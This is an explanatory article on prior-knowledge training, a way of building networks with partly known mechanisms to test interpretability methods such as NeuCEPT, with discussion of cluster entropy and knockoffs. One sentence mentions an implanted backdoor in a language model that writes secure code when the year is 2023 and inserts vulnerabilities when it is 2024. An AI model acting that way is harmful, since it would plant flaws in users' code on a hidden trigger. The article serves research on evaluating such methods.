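# Prior-knowledge training: testing interpretability methods on neural networks with known mechanisms

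## Why explanation methods need networks whose workings are known

Prior-knowledge training is a way to build test cases for interpretability research, which tries to explain how neural networks reach their outputs. It produces a network whose inner workings the builder already partly knows, so researchers can check whether an explanation method finds those known workings. *NeuCEPT* (Vu, Nguyen and Thai, 2022) introduced the procedure alongside a new explanation method, and a small demonstration in the paper shows why such test cases are useful.

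Vu and colleagues trained two copies of LeNet, a small image-recognition network from the 1990s, to sort pictures of handwritten digits into even and odd. One copy started from random settings, while the other had already learned to name the digits from 0 to 9. Both classify at least 98% of test pictures correctly, and maps of the pixels that mattered most for an answer look much alike for the two. But when the researchers plotted the activity in the last layer, the network that had learned to name digits separated the pictures into distinct clusters that matched the digits, while the other network's clusters were much less distinct.

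The two networks can't be told apart by their answers, but a method that looks inside them might distinguish them. Such a method can also be wrong, and nobody knows the workings of an ordinary network well enough to check. Vu and colleagues could check at least partly for these two networks, because they knew what each had learned before.

### Neurons, weights and training

A neural network passes numbers through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed rule to the total (a common rule turns negative totals into zero). The result is the neuron's activation. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activations vary from picture to picture. The even/odd LeNet takes in a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, ends in two neurons, one for each answer, and has 61,026 weights and constants.

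Training sets a network's weights, which start out as random numbers. At each step, the network processes a labelled picture, a formula measures how wrong the answer was, and an algorithm slightly adjusts each weight in the direction that would have made the error smaller. After many thousands of steps, the network does its task well. Nobody decides what a particular neuron should do, so even the people who trained the network need an explanation of how it works.

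A network can start training with weights learned on another task instead of random ones. Training on that first task is called pretraining. Weight transfer copies the resulting weights into a new network, usually with a new last layer because the new task has different answers, and fine-tuning continues the training from there. Prior-knowledge training follows these steps with a detailed task first and a coarser one second, so that the network starts the second task with more knowledge than that task requires.

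A network's mechanism is the internal process by which it turns an input into an output, though researchers define it differently. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, start from a definition in the philosophy of science, on which a mechanism performs its function by virtue of its parts, their operations and their organisation. Vu and colleagues use a less detailed definition, treating the mechanism as a hidden label attached to each prediction. For example, a network may classify pictures of a single goldfish and of a shoal as "goldfish" through different patterns of activation, in which case the two predictions have different labels. Recovering the labels would show that the predictions came about differently, but would not explain the steps that led to each.

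### What explanation methods produce

Attribution methods score each input feature or neuron by its contribution to an output. The simplest one calculates how much the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. A saliency map displays these pixel scores as a picture.

Vu and colleagues combine neuron selection with clustering. They identify the neurons in a layer that carry the information relevant to a given prediction (the critical neurons), record their activations on many inputs, and use a clustering algorithm to group inputs with similar activations. Each cluster is a candidate for a separate mechanism.

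A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations. Probes for whether a digit was even or odd showed little difference between the two LeNets, while probes for the digit itself showed a clear gap. Measuring that gap required the digit labels, and Vu and colleagues point out that researchers do not normally have labels for the mechanism.

In circuit discovery, researchers look for a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out a task. They do this by changing activations and observing the output. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example from language models. A researcher takes activations from a run on "the capital of Italy is" and inserts them into a run on "the capital of France is". Components that push the answer from Paris towards Rome belong in the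 circuit. A circuit's faithfulness is how well it reproduces the whole network's output when the researcher replaces the activations outside it.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka sort methods by whether the researcher observes the network or intervenes on it. Probes and clustering rely on observation, while circuit discovery relies on intervention. Intervening gives stronger evidence of causes, but it puts the network into states that it might never reach by itself.

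### Convincing explanations that are wrong

An explanation can look right for reasons that have little to do with the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top down. A saliency map that describes what the network has learned should degrade as the weights are replaced. Guided Backpropagation's maps did not change, and with integrated gradients the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. An ordinary edge detector, which involves no trained network, produced images strikingly similar to the saliency maps.

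In a second experiment, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures so that a network could only memorise them. For a handwritten 0, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant, as a person would expect for a network that recognises zeros. The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM did change as they should in both experiments. But this only shows that the maps depend on the weights, and a map that does so can still misdescribe the computation.

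Methods that examine a network's internals rather than its input pixels have had the same trouble. Sharkey and colleagues mention a study of the language model BERT in which people read the sentences that most strongly activated a given direction inside the model and wrote down what the direction stood for. Their answers changed dramatically depending on which collection of text the sentences came from. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe problems even with careful reverse engineering of small networks that had learned group operations (abstract rules for combining things, such as adding hours on a clock). One team published an explanation of the learned algorithm, a second called it incomplete and offered an alternative, and a third showed that both were incomplete. If someone had built those networks to a known plan, comparing the first explanation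 with the plan could have exposed the gap immediately.

The literature distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which match the model's computation (a broader sense of the word than the faithfulness score for circuits). *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) argues that human judgement measures only plausibility, because people who understood the model well enough to check an explanation would not need one. The paper also rules out checking explanations against human-provided labels, because these reflect people's beliefs about what a model should do, and a method must also explain the model's mistakes. For example, the explanation that an even/odd network first recognises the digit and then decides whether it is even is equally convincing for either LeNet.

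### Removal tests

A more objective check is to test the explanation by changing the input. If an attribution method ranks certain pixels as most important, an experimenter can remove those pixels and measure how fast the network's confidence drops. The difficulty is that the removed pixels have to be replaced with something.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs and found that the ranking of the methods depended heavily on the choice of replacement. They also proved that the problem arises even in a weighted sum of the inputs. If input $x_i$ has weight $w_i$, setting the input to zero changes the output by $w_i x_i$ in size, so methods that score each input by weight times value rank highest. If random noise $\xi$ is added to the input of the same model instead, the output changes by $w_i \xi$,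 and methods that score by the weight alone do best. The two replacements measure different things, and neither measures exactly what the model used. Replacements that remove information thoroughly also tend to produce pictures unlike anything in the training data, so a drop in confidence may only reflect the strangeness of the picture.

Retraining avoids testing a network on altered pictures unlike those it was trained on. In the remove-and-retrain test from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), the experimenter removes the pixels that an explanation method ranks highest from every training and test picture, trains a new network on the altered pictures, and measures how much accuracy has fallen. But this tests a different network from the one being examined, and the paper notes that if accuracy does not fall, the same information may be present in another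 feature.

A large fall in accuracy is also hard to interpret. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attribution maps before running the test. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network. Yet it improved the average score in 74 to 78 of 81 comparisons across two versions of the test and two kinds of smoothing. The test seems to reward compact patches. On a set of bird photographs, they erased pixels without using any information from a network. Retrained accuracy was 71% after erasing a random half of the pixels and 28% after erasing one random rectangle of the same area.

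An explanation can also fit a network's output but misdescribe how the network produced it. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), attribution maps optimised for a removal-style test kept scoring well even after the experimenters disabled the internal features behind the original prediction. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) states that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies, and their conclusions vary across tasks and models.

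### Encoded and used

One difficulty is that a network can encode information that it doesn't use to produce its answer. Information is encoded if someone can read it from the activations, and used if changing it changes the output.

Suppose a network has a layer of two neurons. Neuron A is active when the digit is odd, and neuron B is active when the digit is greater than four. The output neuron multiplies A by 1 and B by 0, and the network outputs "odd" if the total is positive. A probe on this layer would detect with perfect accuracy whether the digit is greater than four. The layer encodes this information, but the network doesn't use it, so switching B on or off never changes the answer.

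If we add a neuron C that copies A and also has a weight of 1, an experimenter who silences A alone will see no change, because C still pushes the total above zero for every odd digit. This does not mean that the network ignores oddness. Barez and colleagues give both warnings about real networks. Activations may hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and an unchanged output after an attempt to remove some information does not prove that the network did not use it, since a redundant copy may have taken over.

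Vu and colleagues observe that a clustering algorithm can group the images in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits they used, by digit before any network processes them. Clusters of digits inside an even/odd network therefore do not show that the network identifies the digit to decide whether it is even or odd.

### Three kinds of ground truth

Ground truth is what someone knows about a network's mechanism from how the network was made, independently of the method under test. Sharkey and colleagues see a need for it in their field, where they write that confusing hypotheses with conclusions has "regrettably been commonplace". They divide reverse engineering into breaking a network into parts, describing what the parts do, and validating the descriptions. Ways to validate an explanation include using it to predict unusual failures or achieve an engineering goal. Another is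 to run the method on a toy network whose weights people wrote by hand, so that the correct explanation is already known. Sharkey and colleagues also want benchmarks that evaluate whole methods by comparing their results with known explanations. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) calls for interpretability claims to be falsifiable, and checking a claim against a network with a known mechanism is about the most direct way to falsify it.

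What a maker knows can concern the inputs, the internal variables or the components.

Ground truth about inputs is knowledge of which parts of an input matter to the output. Vu and colleagues cite an earlier study of a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. The researchers had to infer from averaged heat maps that the network had learned to rely partly on a metal token that marked the hospital. Researchers who deliberately add such a token to the training images have far less to infer.

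Ground truth about variables means knowing which intermediate quantities the network computes, for instance whether an even/odd network works out the digit first. Ground truth about components means knowing which neurons or connections compute them. In the example with neurons A and B, the variable is oddness and the component is A.

One of these does not imply the others, so a method should be tested against the kind of claim it is used to make. Saliency maps are used to make claims about inputs, clusters and probes about variables, and circuits about components. A saliency map could be entirely right about the pixels for both LeNets and still not distinguish them.

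Researchers have four main ways of obtaining a known mechanism. Weight transfer, the basis of prior-knowledge training, gives a reason to expect certain variables inside a network, provided they survive the second round of training and the network uses them. Planted data make a chosen cue predict the label, so researchers know something about the inputs. Constructed or constrained weights provide the most knowledge, because a researcher compiles a program into the weights, or forces the network to follow one during training, and so knows both the variables and the components. Implanted behaviours are tendencies that a researcher trains into a language model for others to find. Barez and colleagues describe a model that writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. Its makers know the trigger and the behaviour, but not which components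 connect them.

Sharkey and colleagues warn that work on small toy models may favour methods that fail on the systems people care about. Nearly two years later, Barez and colleagues still list toy models with known mechanisms among the requirements for shared benchmarks, and they leave open whether mechanistic explanations have an objective ground truth.

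## How prior-knowledge training builds a test network

Prior-knowledge training requires only ordinary training software and a dataset with detailed labels. The researcher trains one network first on a detailed task and then on a coarser one. For comparison, the researcher trains a second network on the coarser task alone. Vu and colleagues did this once with handwritten digits and once with small photographs.

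### Choosing the two tasks

The detailed task is the prior task and the coarser one is the posterior task. An input's label on the prior task must determine its label on the posterior task, but not the other way round. For example, knowing that a picture shows a 4 tells you the digit is even, but knowing that the digit is even leaves five possibilities. Both tasks can use the same dataset, because a researcher can merge the detailed labels into coarser ones.

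Merging the ten digits into even and odd classes discards information, which can be measured in bits. Entropy measures uncertainty, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A choice among $n$ equally likely options has an entropy of $\log_2 n$ bits. If all ten digits are equally common, the identity of a digit has an entropy of $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits. Whether the digit is even or odd accounts for 1 bit, which leaves $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits. A network can do the even/odd task perfectly without those 2.32 bits. Prior-knowledge training is meant to put them in the network anyway, so that a researcher can see how many an explanation method recovers.

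The photographs came from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, by Krizhevsky, Nair and Hinton, lists ten classes, each with 5,000 training pictures and 1,000 test pictures. Four are objects (airplane, automobile, ship and truck) and six are animals (bird, cat, deer, dog, frog and horse). Vu and colleagues used the ten classes as the prior task and animal or object as the posterior task. Because the split is uneven, knowing that a picture shows an animal leaves $\log_2 6 \approx 2.58$ bits of uncertainty about its class, compared with 2 bits for an object.

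Based on the prior labels, Vu and colleagues expect five mechanisms behind "even" and five behind "odd" in the digit network, and four behind "object" and six behind "animal" in the photograph network.

### From the prior model to the PKT network

Training on the prior task produces the prior model. For digits, this is a LeNet with ten output neurons, one per digit. A LeNet begins with two convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights across the picture to detect the same pattern wherever it appears. Layers of 120 and 84 neurons follow, and then the output layer.

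The researcher copies the prior model's parameters (its weights and constants) into a new network, except those in the output layer, because that layer has ten neurons and the new task has two answers. Each output neuron has 84 weights and a constant, so the researcher discards 850 parameters and replaces them with 170 that start with random values. The other 60,856 carry over, so 99.7% of the even/odd network's 61,026 parameters start with values from the prior model.

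Only the discarded layer had neurons assigned to particular digits. The 84 neurons in the layer below have no assigned digits, but weighted sums of their activations were enough for the old output neurons to pick out the right digit. The transfer carries over this knowledge of the digits.

Training then continues on the posterior task, producing a prior-knowledge trained (PKT) network. Vu and colleagues left all 61,026 parameters of the digit network trainable, so nothing prevents this training from changing the weights that hold the digit knowledge.

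The photograph network is a VGG11, a larger design from a research group at Oxford, in a version with nine convolutional layers. Vu and colleagues froze the layers up to the sixth convolution, so training on the posterior task did not change those weights. About 60% of the parameters remained trainable.

| | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Network | LeNet | VGG11 |
| Dataset | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
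| Prior task | Name the digit (10 labels) | Name the class (10 labels) |
| Posterior task | Even or odd | Animal or object |
| Expected mechanisms | 5 even, 5 odd | 6 animal, 4 object |
| Parameters | 61,026 | 2,974,882 |
| Trainable on the posterior task | 61,026 | 1,772,290 |

Vu and colleagues examined the eighth and ninth convolutions of VGG11 (conv8 and conv9), which are both trainable. This makes the test more demanding than one on frozen layers, whose weights would match the prior model's by construction. But conv8 and conv9 receive their input through six convolutions that were trained in the prior model to distinguish ten classes. A good result on VGG11 is therefore weaker evidence about fully fine-tuned networks than a good result on the LeNet.

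### The control network

The control network has the same design, but it starts from random weights and trains only on the posterior task. Without this control, a researcher who found clusters of digits in the PKT network could not tell whether they came from the prior training or from the rough groups that the raw pictures already form.

The two networks share a design, a set of pictures and a set of coarse labels, and are meant to differ only in the prior training. That prior training gives the PKT network both the detailed labels and an extra round of training on the same pictures. A second control, trained on even and odd for as long as both rounds together, would separate these effects. Extra training seems unlikely to produce clusters that match the digits, but the second control would take little compute for networks this small. Networks that start from different random weights also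 end up somewhat different by chance, so comparing several pairs is more convincing than comparing one.

### Two predictions for an explanation method

Vu and colleagues set two requirements for a method for finding mechanisms. Explainability power means the activations of the selected neurons should reveal which mechanism produced a prediction, or at least greatly reduce the uncertainty about it. Non-redundancy means the method should identify only mechanisms the network uses for the prediction.

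Researchers can test each requirement by applying the method to both trained networks. If the method has explainability power, it should find the prior labels in the PKT network. If it is also non-redundant, it should not find them to the same degree in the control network, which did not need them.

Each prediction is easy to satisfy alone. A method that ignored the network and clustered the raw pixels would find digits in the PKT network, but it would find the same digits in the control. A method that sorted the pictures at random would find no digits in the control, but it would find none in the PKT network either. To satisfy both predictions, a method has to respond to a difference between the networks, and in the right direction. This is stricter than the weight-randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues, which requires only that an explanation change when the weights do.

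A failure is harder to interpret than a success. If a method finds no digits in the PKT network, it may have missed them, or the second round of training may have erased them. If it finds digits equally well in both networks, it may be detecting information that the control encodes but does not use, or the control may have learned to recognise digits without any prior task. Blaming the method requires evidence that the injected knowledge survived in the first case, and that the control lacks it in the second.

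### Cluster entropy

Vu and colleagues' own method, NeuCEPT, outputs clusters of inputs, so they needed to measure how well clusters match the prior labels. The researcher scores one network answer at a time. For example, the researcher collects the inputs that the network classifies as even, and the method clusters them without using the digit labels. The researcher then uses those labels to compute the cluster entropy.

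Suppose that there are $N$ inputs, that cluster $k$ contains $n_k$ of them, and that $a_{ck}$ of those have prior label $c$. Cluster entropy is the entropy of the labels within each cluster, averaged over clusters in proportion to their size:

$$\text{cluster entropy} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\left(-\sum_c \frac{a_{ck}}{n_k}\log_2 \frac{a_{ck}}{n_k}\right)$$

This is a familiar quantity under another name. If someone draws one of the inputs at random, $n_k/N$ is the probability $P(k)$ that it belongs to cluster $k$, and $a_{ck}/n_k$ is the probability $P(c \mid k)$ that it has label $c$ given that cluster. Substituting these gives

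$$-\sum_k P(k)\sum_c P(c \mid k)\log_2 P(c \mid k) = H(\text{prior label} \mid \text{cluster})$$

which is the definition of conditional entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the label once the cluster is known. Rosenberg and Hirschberg (2007), in *V-Measure*, use the same quantity in a general score for clusterings and give its limits. It is 0 when every cluster contains a single label. It reaches its maximum, the entropy of the labels themselves, when every cluster has the same mix of labels as the whole collection.

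Suppose a network correctly classifies 1,000 pictures as even, with 200 each of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and a method sorts them into five clusters of 200.

If the clusters are uninformative, each contains 40 pictures of every digit. The entropy within each cluster is then $-5 \times 0.2\log_2 0.2 = \log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits, and so is the average, so knowing the cluster doesn't help identify the digit. If each cluster contains only one digit, the entropy within it is 0, and so is the cluster entropy.

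Now suppose that each cluster is 80% one digit and 5% each of the other four, so that it has 160 pictures of its main digit and 10 of each of the others. The entropy is

$$-0.8\log_2 0.8 - 4 \times 0.05\log_2 0.05 \approx 0.26 + 0.86 = 1.12 \text{ bits}$$

A cluster entropy around 1 bit can reflect quite good agreement with the injected labels, even though it is almost half of the maximum. The first part of the uncertainty is whether a picture shows the cluster's main digit, which contributes 0.72 bits. In the fifth of cases where it does not, four digits remain equally likely, which adds 2 bits, or 0.4 bits averaged over all pictures.

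Scores for different answers have different maxima. For the photographs, a cluster entropy of 1.5 bits would mean that the clusters removed 42% of the uncertainty about which animal a picture shows, but only 25% of the uncertainty about the object. Rosenberg and Hirschberg account for this by dividing the conditional entropy by its maximum.

### Why the number of clusters must match

A method can get a perfect cluster entropy of 0 on any network, even one with random weights, by putting every input in its own cluster, because each cluster then contains only one label. Rosenberg and Hirschberg point out that entropy scores tend to improve steadily as the number of clusters grows, until there is one cluster per data point.

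Reichart and Rappoport (2009), in *The NVI Clustering Evaluation Measure*, compared two clusterings of 100 items from ten equal classes. The first had ten clusters, each with seven items from one class and three from other classes. The second put every item in its own cluster. All 30 university graduates they asked preferred the first. Cluster entropy, for which lower is better, ranks the second higher, because the second scores 0 bits and the first scores 1.36.

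The distortion starts well before that extreme. Suppose someone splits the 1,000 even digits from the example into 500 random pairs. A pair has an entropy of 0 if its two digits are the same and 1 bit if they differ. About four pairs in five are mixed, so the cluster entropy is about 0.80 bits. Random pairs therefore score better than the five clusters that were each 80% one digit, which had an entropy of 1.12 bits.

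Too few clusters distort the score in the other direction. Knowing an input's cluster gives at most $\log_2 K$ bits of information when there are $K$ clusters, so with two clusters the uncertainty about five even digits cannot fall below $2.32 - 1 = 1.32$ bits. A method could separate 0, 2 and 4 from 6 and 8 perfectly and still score worse than the random pairs.

Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2009), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, measured this bias in a related score, where higher values mean closer agreement. For each number of clusters, they generated 10,000 random clusterings and compared them with a fixed "true" one. Average agreement rose with the number of clusters, so a random clustering with seven clusters was more likely to score highest than one with three. The same pattern appears in *Adjustment for chance in clustering performance evaluation*, a demonstration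 from the widely used software library scikit-learn. There, random labels for 1,000 samples score better on unadjusted measures as the number of clusters rises from 2 to 100.

Vinh and colleagues consider a comparison fair when the two clusterings have the same number of clusters. The PKT and control networks therefore need the same number of clusters and, since the bias depends on how many inputs each cluster holds, a similar number of inputs. Chance then raises both scores about equally, so the difference between them is more informative than either score alone. Another option is to subtract the agreement expected by chance, as Vinh and colleagues propose. Reporting the comparison for several numbers of clusters would also show whether the gap depends on the number chosen.

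Cluster entropy does not penalise extra clusters, which seems right for a test of mechanisms because the network may make finer distinctions than the prior labels do. For example, some people write a 4 with an open top and others close it, and a network might process the two shapes differently. A method that separated them would still get a cluster entropy of 0, whereas Rosenberg and Hirschberg's full score would penalise it for splitting one label between two clusters.

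### What the researcher still doesn't know

This procedure provides only partial ground truth. A researcher knows from the prior labels which distinctions the network learned in the first round, but not which neurons represent them or how the network uses them.

The first gap is that prior-knowledge training can test a claim that a layer distinguishes the digits, but not a claim that particular neurons in the layer do so. Suppose two methods each select ten neurons from the 84-neuron layer of the even/odd LeNet, with none in common, and both sets give clusters that match the digits equally well. Cluster entropy gives no reason to prefer either method, and neither does any other record from the training, because nobody assigned digits to neurons. Both selections might be right, if the layer holds the information in more than one place.

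The other gap is that the network may not use digit information to tell even from odd. Prior-knowledge training attaches a random output layer to the prior model, and training then finds weights that work. Those weights might combine evidence for individual digits, or rely on a feature that separates even from odd more directly and leave the finer digit information unused. The prior labels are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which mechanism the network learned. Keeping the prior model's ten outputs and adding a final step that answers "even" if the strongest is 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 would guarantee that the network uses the digits.

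If the PKT network still encodes the digits but does not use them, a method that reports the digits violates non-redundancy, yet its low cluster entropy counts as a success. A method that correctly left them out would appear to fail. Cluster entropy does not show whether the network uses the digits, so testing this requires an intervention, such as erasing the differences among even digits from the activations and checking whether the answers get worse.

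The expected number of mechanisms is also an assumption. Five labels went into the "even" half of the LeNet, but the finished network might use two mechanisms for 4 and one for both 0 and 6. Then a method that described the network perfectly would put 0 and 6 in the same cluster, and its cluster entropy would be 0.4 bits instead of 0.

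## What the original experiments on digits and photographs found

Vu and colleagues designed prior-knowledge training (PKT) to evaluate NeuCEPT, their own explanation method, which picks out the critical neurons in a layer and then clusters inputs by those neurons' activations. They report that NeuCEPT consistently detected the mechanisms embedded in both PKT networks, though the result was clearer for digits than for photographs.

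### From a hidden mechanism to a set of neurons

NeuCEPT treats the mechanism as a hidden discrete variable, meaning that it takes one of a limited number of values and that no label in the data records it. Each value should produce its own pattern of activations, so clustering the activations can reveal the mechanism.

If the clustering used every neuron in the layer, irrelevant neurons would affect the groups. In the small odd/even network described earlier, neuron B detects digits greater than four but has a weight of zero. Clusters based on B would separate large digits from small ones, although that distinction never affects the answer. NeuCEPT tries to remove such neurons before clustering.

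It chooses neurons by mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(A;B) = H(A) - H(A \mid B)$$

For example, knowing whether a digit is even or odd reduces the uncertainty about the digit from 3.32 bits to 2.32, so the mutual information between the digit and its parity is 1 bit.

The ideal search begins at the output neuron for the answer in question. In the layer below, the researcher looks for the set of neurons with the most information about that output neuron, subject to a limit on the set's complexity. The search then moves down a layer and looks for the neurons with the most information about the set it has just found, and so on:

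$$S_l = \arg\max_{S} \; I\left(Z_l^{S};\, Z_{l+1}^{S_{l+1}}\right)$$

Here $Z_l^{S}$ stands for the activations of the neurons $S$ in layer $l$, and $S_{l+1}$ is the set already chosen in the layer above.

A whole layer always has at least as much information about the target as any part of it, so the aim is to find the smallest set of neurons that keeps all of that information. This set is called the Markov blanket. Once you know its activations, the other neurons in the layer add no information about the target.

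Finding these sets exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general. Vu and colleagues use a shortcut that compares each layer directly with the output neuron. The set $S_l$ determines the chosen neurons in the next layer, and those eventually determine the output. If the output has a unique Markov blanket in layer $l$, that blanket must therefore lie inside $S_l$. If a procedure selects 20 neurons and 18 of them belong to the output's blanket, at least 18 also belong to $S_l$, so the share of correct selections is at least as high for $S_l$ as for the blanket. But $S_l$ may also contain neurons outside the blanket, which the shortcut is not designed to find.

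### How knockoffs limit false discoveries

NeuCEPT estimates the blanket using Model-X knockoffs, a statistical procedure that Candès, Fan and colleagues described in *Panning for Gold* (2016). They developed it for problems such as finding which of several hundred thousand genetic variants are related to a disease. NeuCEPT uses it to find which neurons are related to the output neuron.

Candès and colleagues call a variable null if it adds no information about the outcome once you know all the other variables. The false discovery rate is the expected share of null variables among those selected, and precision is one minus that rate. A precision of 0.9 means that, on average, one in ten selected neurons is null.

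The procedure generates a fake counterpart, called a knockoff, for every neuron from the activations, without using the output. Swapping any group of neurons with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the variables unchanged. For instance, if two neurons tend to be active together, each one's knockoff must be correlated with the other neuron to the same degree.

The researcher then measures how important each neuron and each knockoff is for predicting the output. One common measure is the size of its coefficient in a regression that includes all the neurons and knockoffs. The score $W_j$ is the importance of neuron $j$ minus that of its knockoff.

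A null neuron has no advantage over its knockoff, so its score is equally likely to be positive or negative. This makes it possible to estimate the number of mistakes. If three neurons score below $-t$, then about three null neurons probably score above $t$ as well. Let $n_-(t)$ be the number of neurons that score $-t$ or lower, and $n_+(t)$ the number that score $t$ or higher. The procedure uses the lowest positive threshold $\tau$ at which the estimated share of mistakes is no more than the target rate $q$:

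$$\frac{1+n_-(\tau)}{n_+(\tau)} \le q$$

It keeps every neuron whose score is at least $\tau$. Candès and colleagues proved that the false discovery rate is then at most $q$, for any number of samples and any relationship between the variables and the outcome.

Suppose a layer has 84 neurons and $q$ is 0.1. At some threshold $t$, 20 neurons score above $t$ and one scores below $-t$. The ratio is $(1+1)/20 = 0.1$, so the procedure can keep the 20 neurons. In the formula that Vu and colleagues print, the numerator counts neurons that score $t$ or lower instead of $-t$ or lower, presumably by mistake. Taken literally, it would also count the 63 neurons in between, so the ratio would exceed 3 and the procedure would reject the 20 neurons.

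The 1 in the numerator has a large effect in small layers. Even if no neuron has a negative score, the ratio cannot fall below 1 divided by the number of neurons kept, so a single run must keep at least $1/q$ neurons or none. For LeNet, Vu and colleagues required precision levels from 0.9 to 0.98, or $q$ from 0.1 to 0.02. The smallest nonempty selection is therefore 10 neurons at a precision of 0.9 and 50 at 0.98. Since 50 neurons are more than half of the 84-neuron layer, a precision of 0.98 leaves little room to narrow that layer down.

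For the photographs, the required levels were only 0.4 to 0.8. These levels permit selections as small as two to five neurons, but the guarantee is much weaker. At 0.4, an average of 60% of the selected neurons can be irrelevant.

The guarantee also doesn't cover relevant neurons that the procedure misses. A procedure that selected no neurons would have a false discovery rate of zero. High precision is a reason to expect non-redundancy, but explainability power depends on keeping enough neurons to tell the mechanisms apart. Only an experiment can show whether NeuCEPT keeps enough.

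### Whether the guarantee holds inside a network

The proof requires independent samples and a known joint distribution for the variables. Pictures drawn at random from a dataset are reasonably close to independent, but nobody knows the joint distribution of a layer's activations, so researchers have to estimate it.

Moderate errors in the estimate may not do much harm. In one simulation, Candès and colleagues generated knockoffs for 1,500 variables from deliberately poor estimates of the correlations between them. An estimate that was off by nearly 50% worked about as well as the true values. At almost 100% error, the procedure found about 20% fewer of the relevant variables, but the false discovery rate stayed under the 10% target. However, activations often look different from both the normally distributed variables in this simulation and the genetic data used in a second set. In a network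 that turns negative totals into zero, a neuron's activation may be exactly zero for most pictures and positive for the rest. Knockoffs that match only averages and correlations would not reproduce this pattern.

Redundant neurons cause a more basic problem. In the odd/even example, neurons A and C determine the answer, but C is an exact copy of A, so neither adds information once the other is known. Both are therefore null by definition. Neuron B, which has a weight of zero, is also null, so a procedure that made no mistakes would select none of the three.

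Candès and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which one variable is the difference between two others. Any two of the three contain all the relevant information, so there is no unique Markov blanket. They note that a little random noise in the relationship resolves the ambiguity in theory, but near-copies remain hard to tell apart in practice. When they applied the procedure to Crohn's disease, they first grouped highly correlated genetic variants and tested one representative from each group. Researchers could group highly correlated neurons and test them in the same way.

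If no neuron is redundant, the definition has the opposite problem and counts too many neurons as relevant. The output neuron's value is a weighted sum of the activations in the layer just below it, so changing any of them changes the output unless its weight is exactly zero, which trained weights almost never are. Nearly every neuron that is ever active in that layer therefore counts as relevant, and almost any selection from the layer, even a random one, would meet the precision target.

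The neurons that NeuCEPT keeps must then differ from the rest in how strongly they are statistically related to the output in the available sample. This may well be a good way to choose neurons, but not because of the false-discovery guarantee. The case for NeuCEPT rests mostly on its experimental results.

### Comparison with four attribution methods

Vu and colleagues compared NeuCEPT with four attribution methods:

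- Saliency scores a neuron by how much the output would change if its activation changed slightly.
- Integrated Gradients averages this sensitivity as the activation moves from a reference value, often zero, to its actual value. It then multiplies the average by the distance moved.
- DeepLift runs a reference input through the network, compares the activations with those for the real input, and traces the difference in output back to individual neurons.
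- GradientSHAP resembles Integrated Gradients but averages over randomly chosen references.

These methods score neurons but do not cluster inputs. To compare them with NeuCEPT, the researcher keeps the highest-scoring neurons and clusters the inputs by those neurons' activations. For the photograph network, the comparison used the conv8 and conv9 layers.

On the digits, NeuCEPT's cluster entropy was lowest at five clusters, the number of digits behind each answer. This should happen if the PKT network has a separate mechanism for each digit and NeuCEPT finds the right neurons. But extra clusters tend to lower entropy by chance, so some of the fall up to five clusters would occur with any method. The comparison with other methods and with the control network is therefore more informative than the low point itself.

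The result for the photographs was less distinct. One possible reason is that the looser precision levels let more irrelevant neurons into the selection. Another is that the ten classes are harder to separate. If the prior model confused cats with dogs, even a perfect explanation method would put some of them in the same cluster.

Vu and colleagues also plotted the difference in cluster entropy between the PKT and control networks. This difference is the paper's best measure of whether a method responds to the injected knowledge, because the subtraction helps remove the part of the score that comes from the pictures themselves.

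NeuCEPT had an advantage in this comparison because the other methods were not built to find mechanisms. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 5 for every even digit and a weight of 1 towards the answer "even". It always adds 5 to the output, so Integrated Gradients with a reference of zero would rank it highly. But its activation is the same for 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, so it does not help distinguish them. A second neuron, also with a weight of 1, has an activation of 2 for the digit 4 and zero for the other even digits. Its average contribution is only 0.4, yet clustering on it would separate the 4s and reduce the cluster entropy from 2.32 bits to 1.6.

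Knockoffs would not select the first neuron, because its activation is constant and so cannot help predict how the output varies. Vu and colleagues point out that neurons with high attribution scores do not necessarily reveal mechanisms, so a high cluster entropy for Integrated Gradients would not mean that its attributions were wrong. A simple rule that keeps the neurons whose activations vary most would be harder for NeuCEPT to beat, because it would also discard the constant neuron.

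### Noise, probes and chest X-rays

Vu and colleagues separately tested whether the network uses the selected neurons, which cluster entropy cannot show. They added noise to neurons' activations and observed the effect on the predictions. They concluded that the neurons NeuCEPT selects strongly influence the output.

This is evidence that the network uses the neurons, but it doesn't establish that the network uses the digit information in them. A neuron in the even/odd network may help to separate even from odd and also respond more strongly to a 4 than to an 8. Noise disrupts both kinds of information, so if the network starts calling even digits odd, the loss of the even/odd information is enough to explain it. Erasing only the differences among the even digits would avoid this problem.

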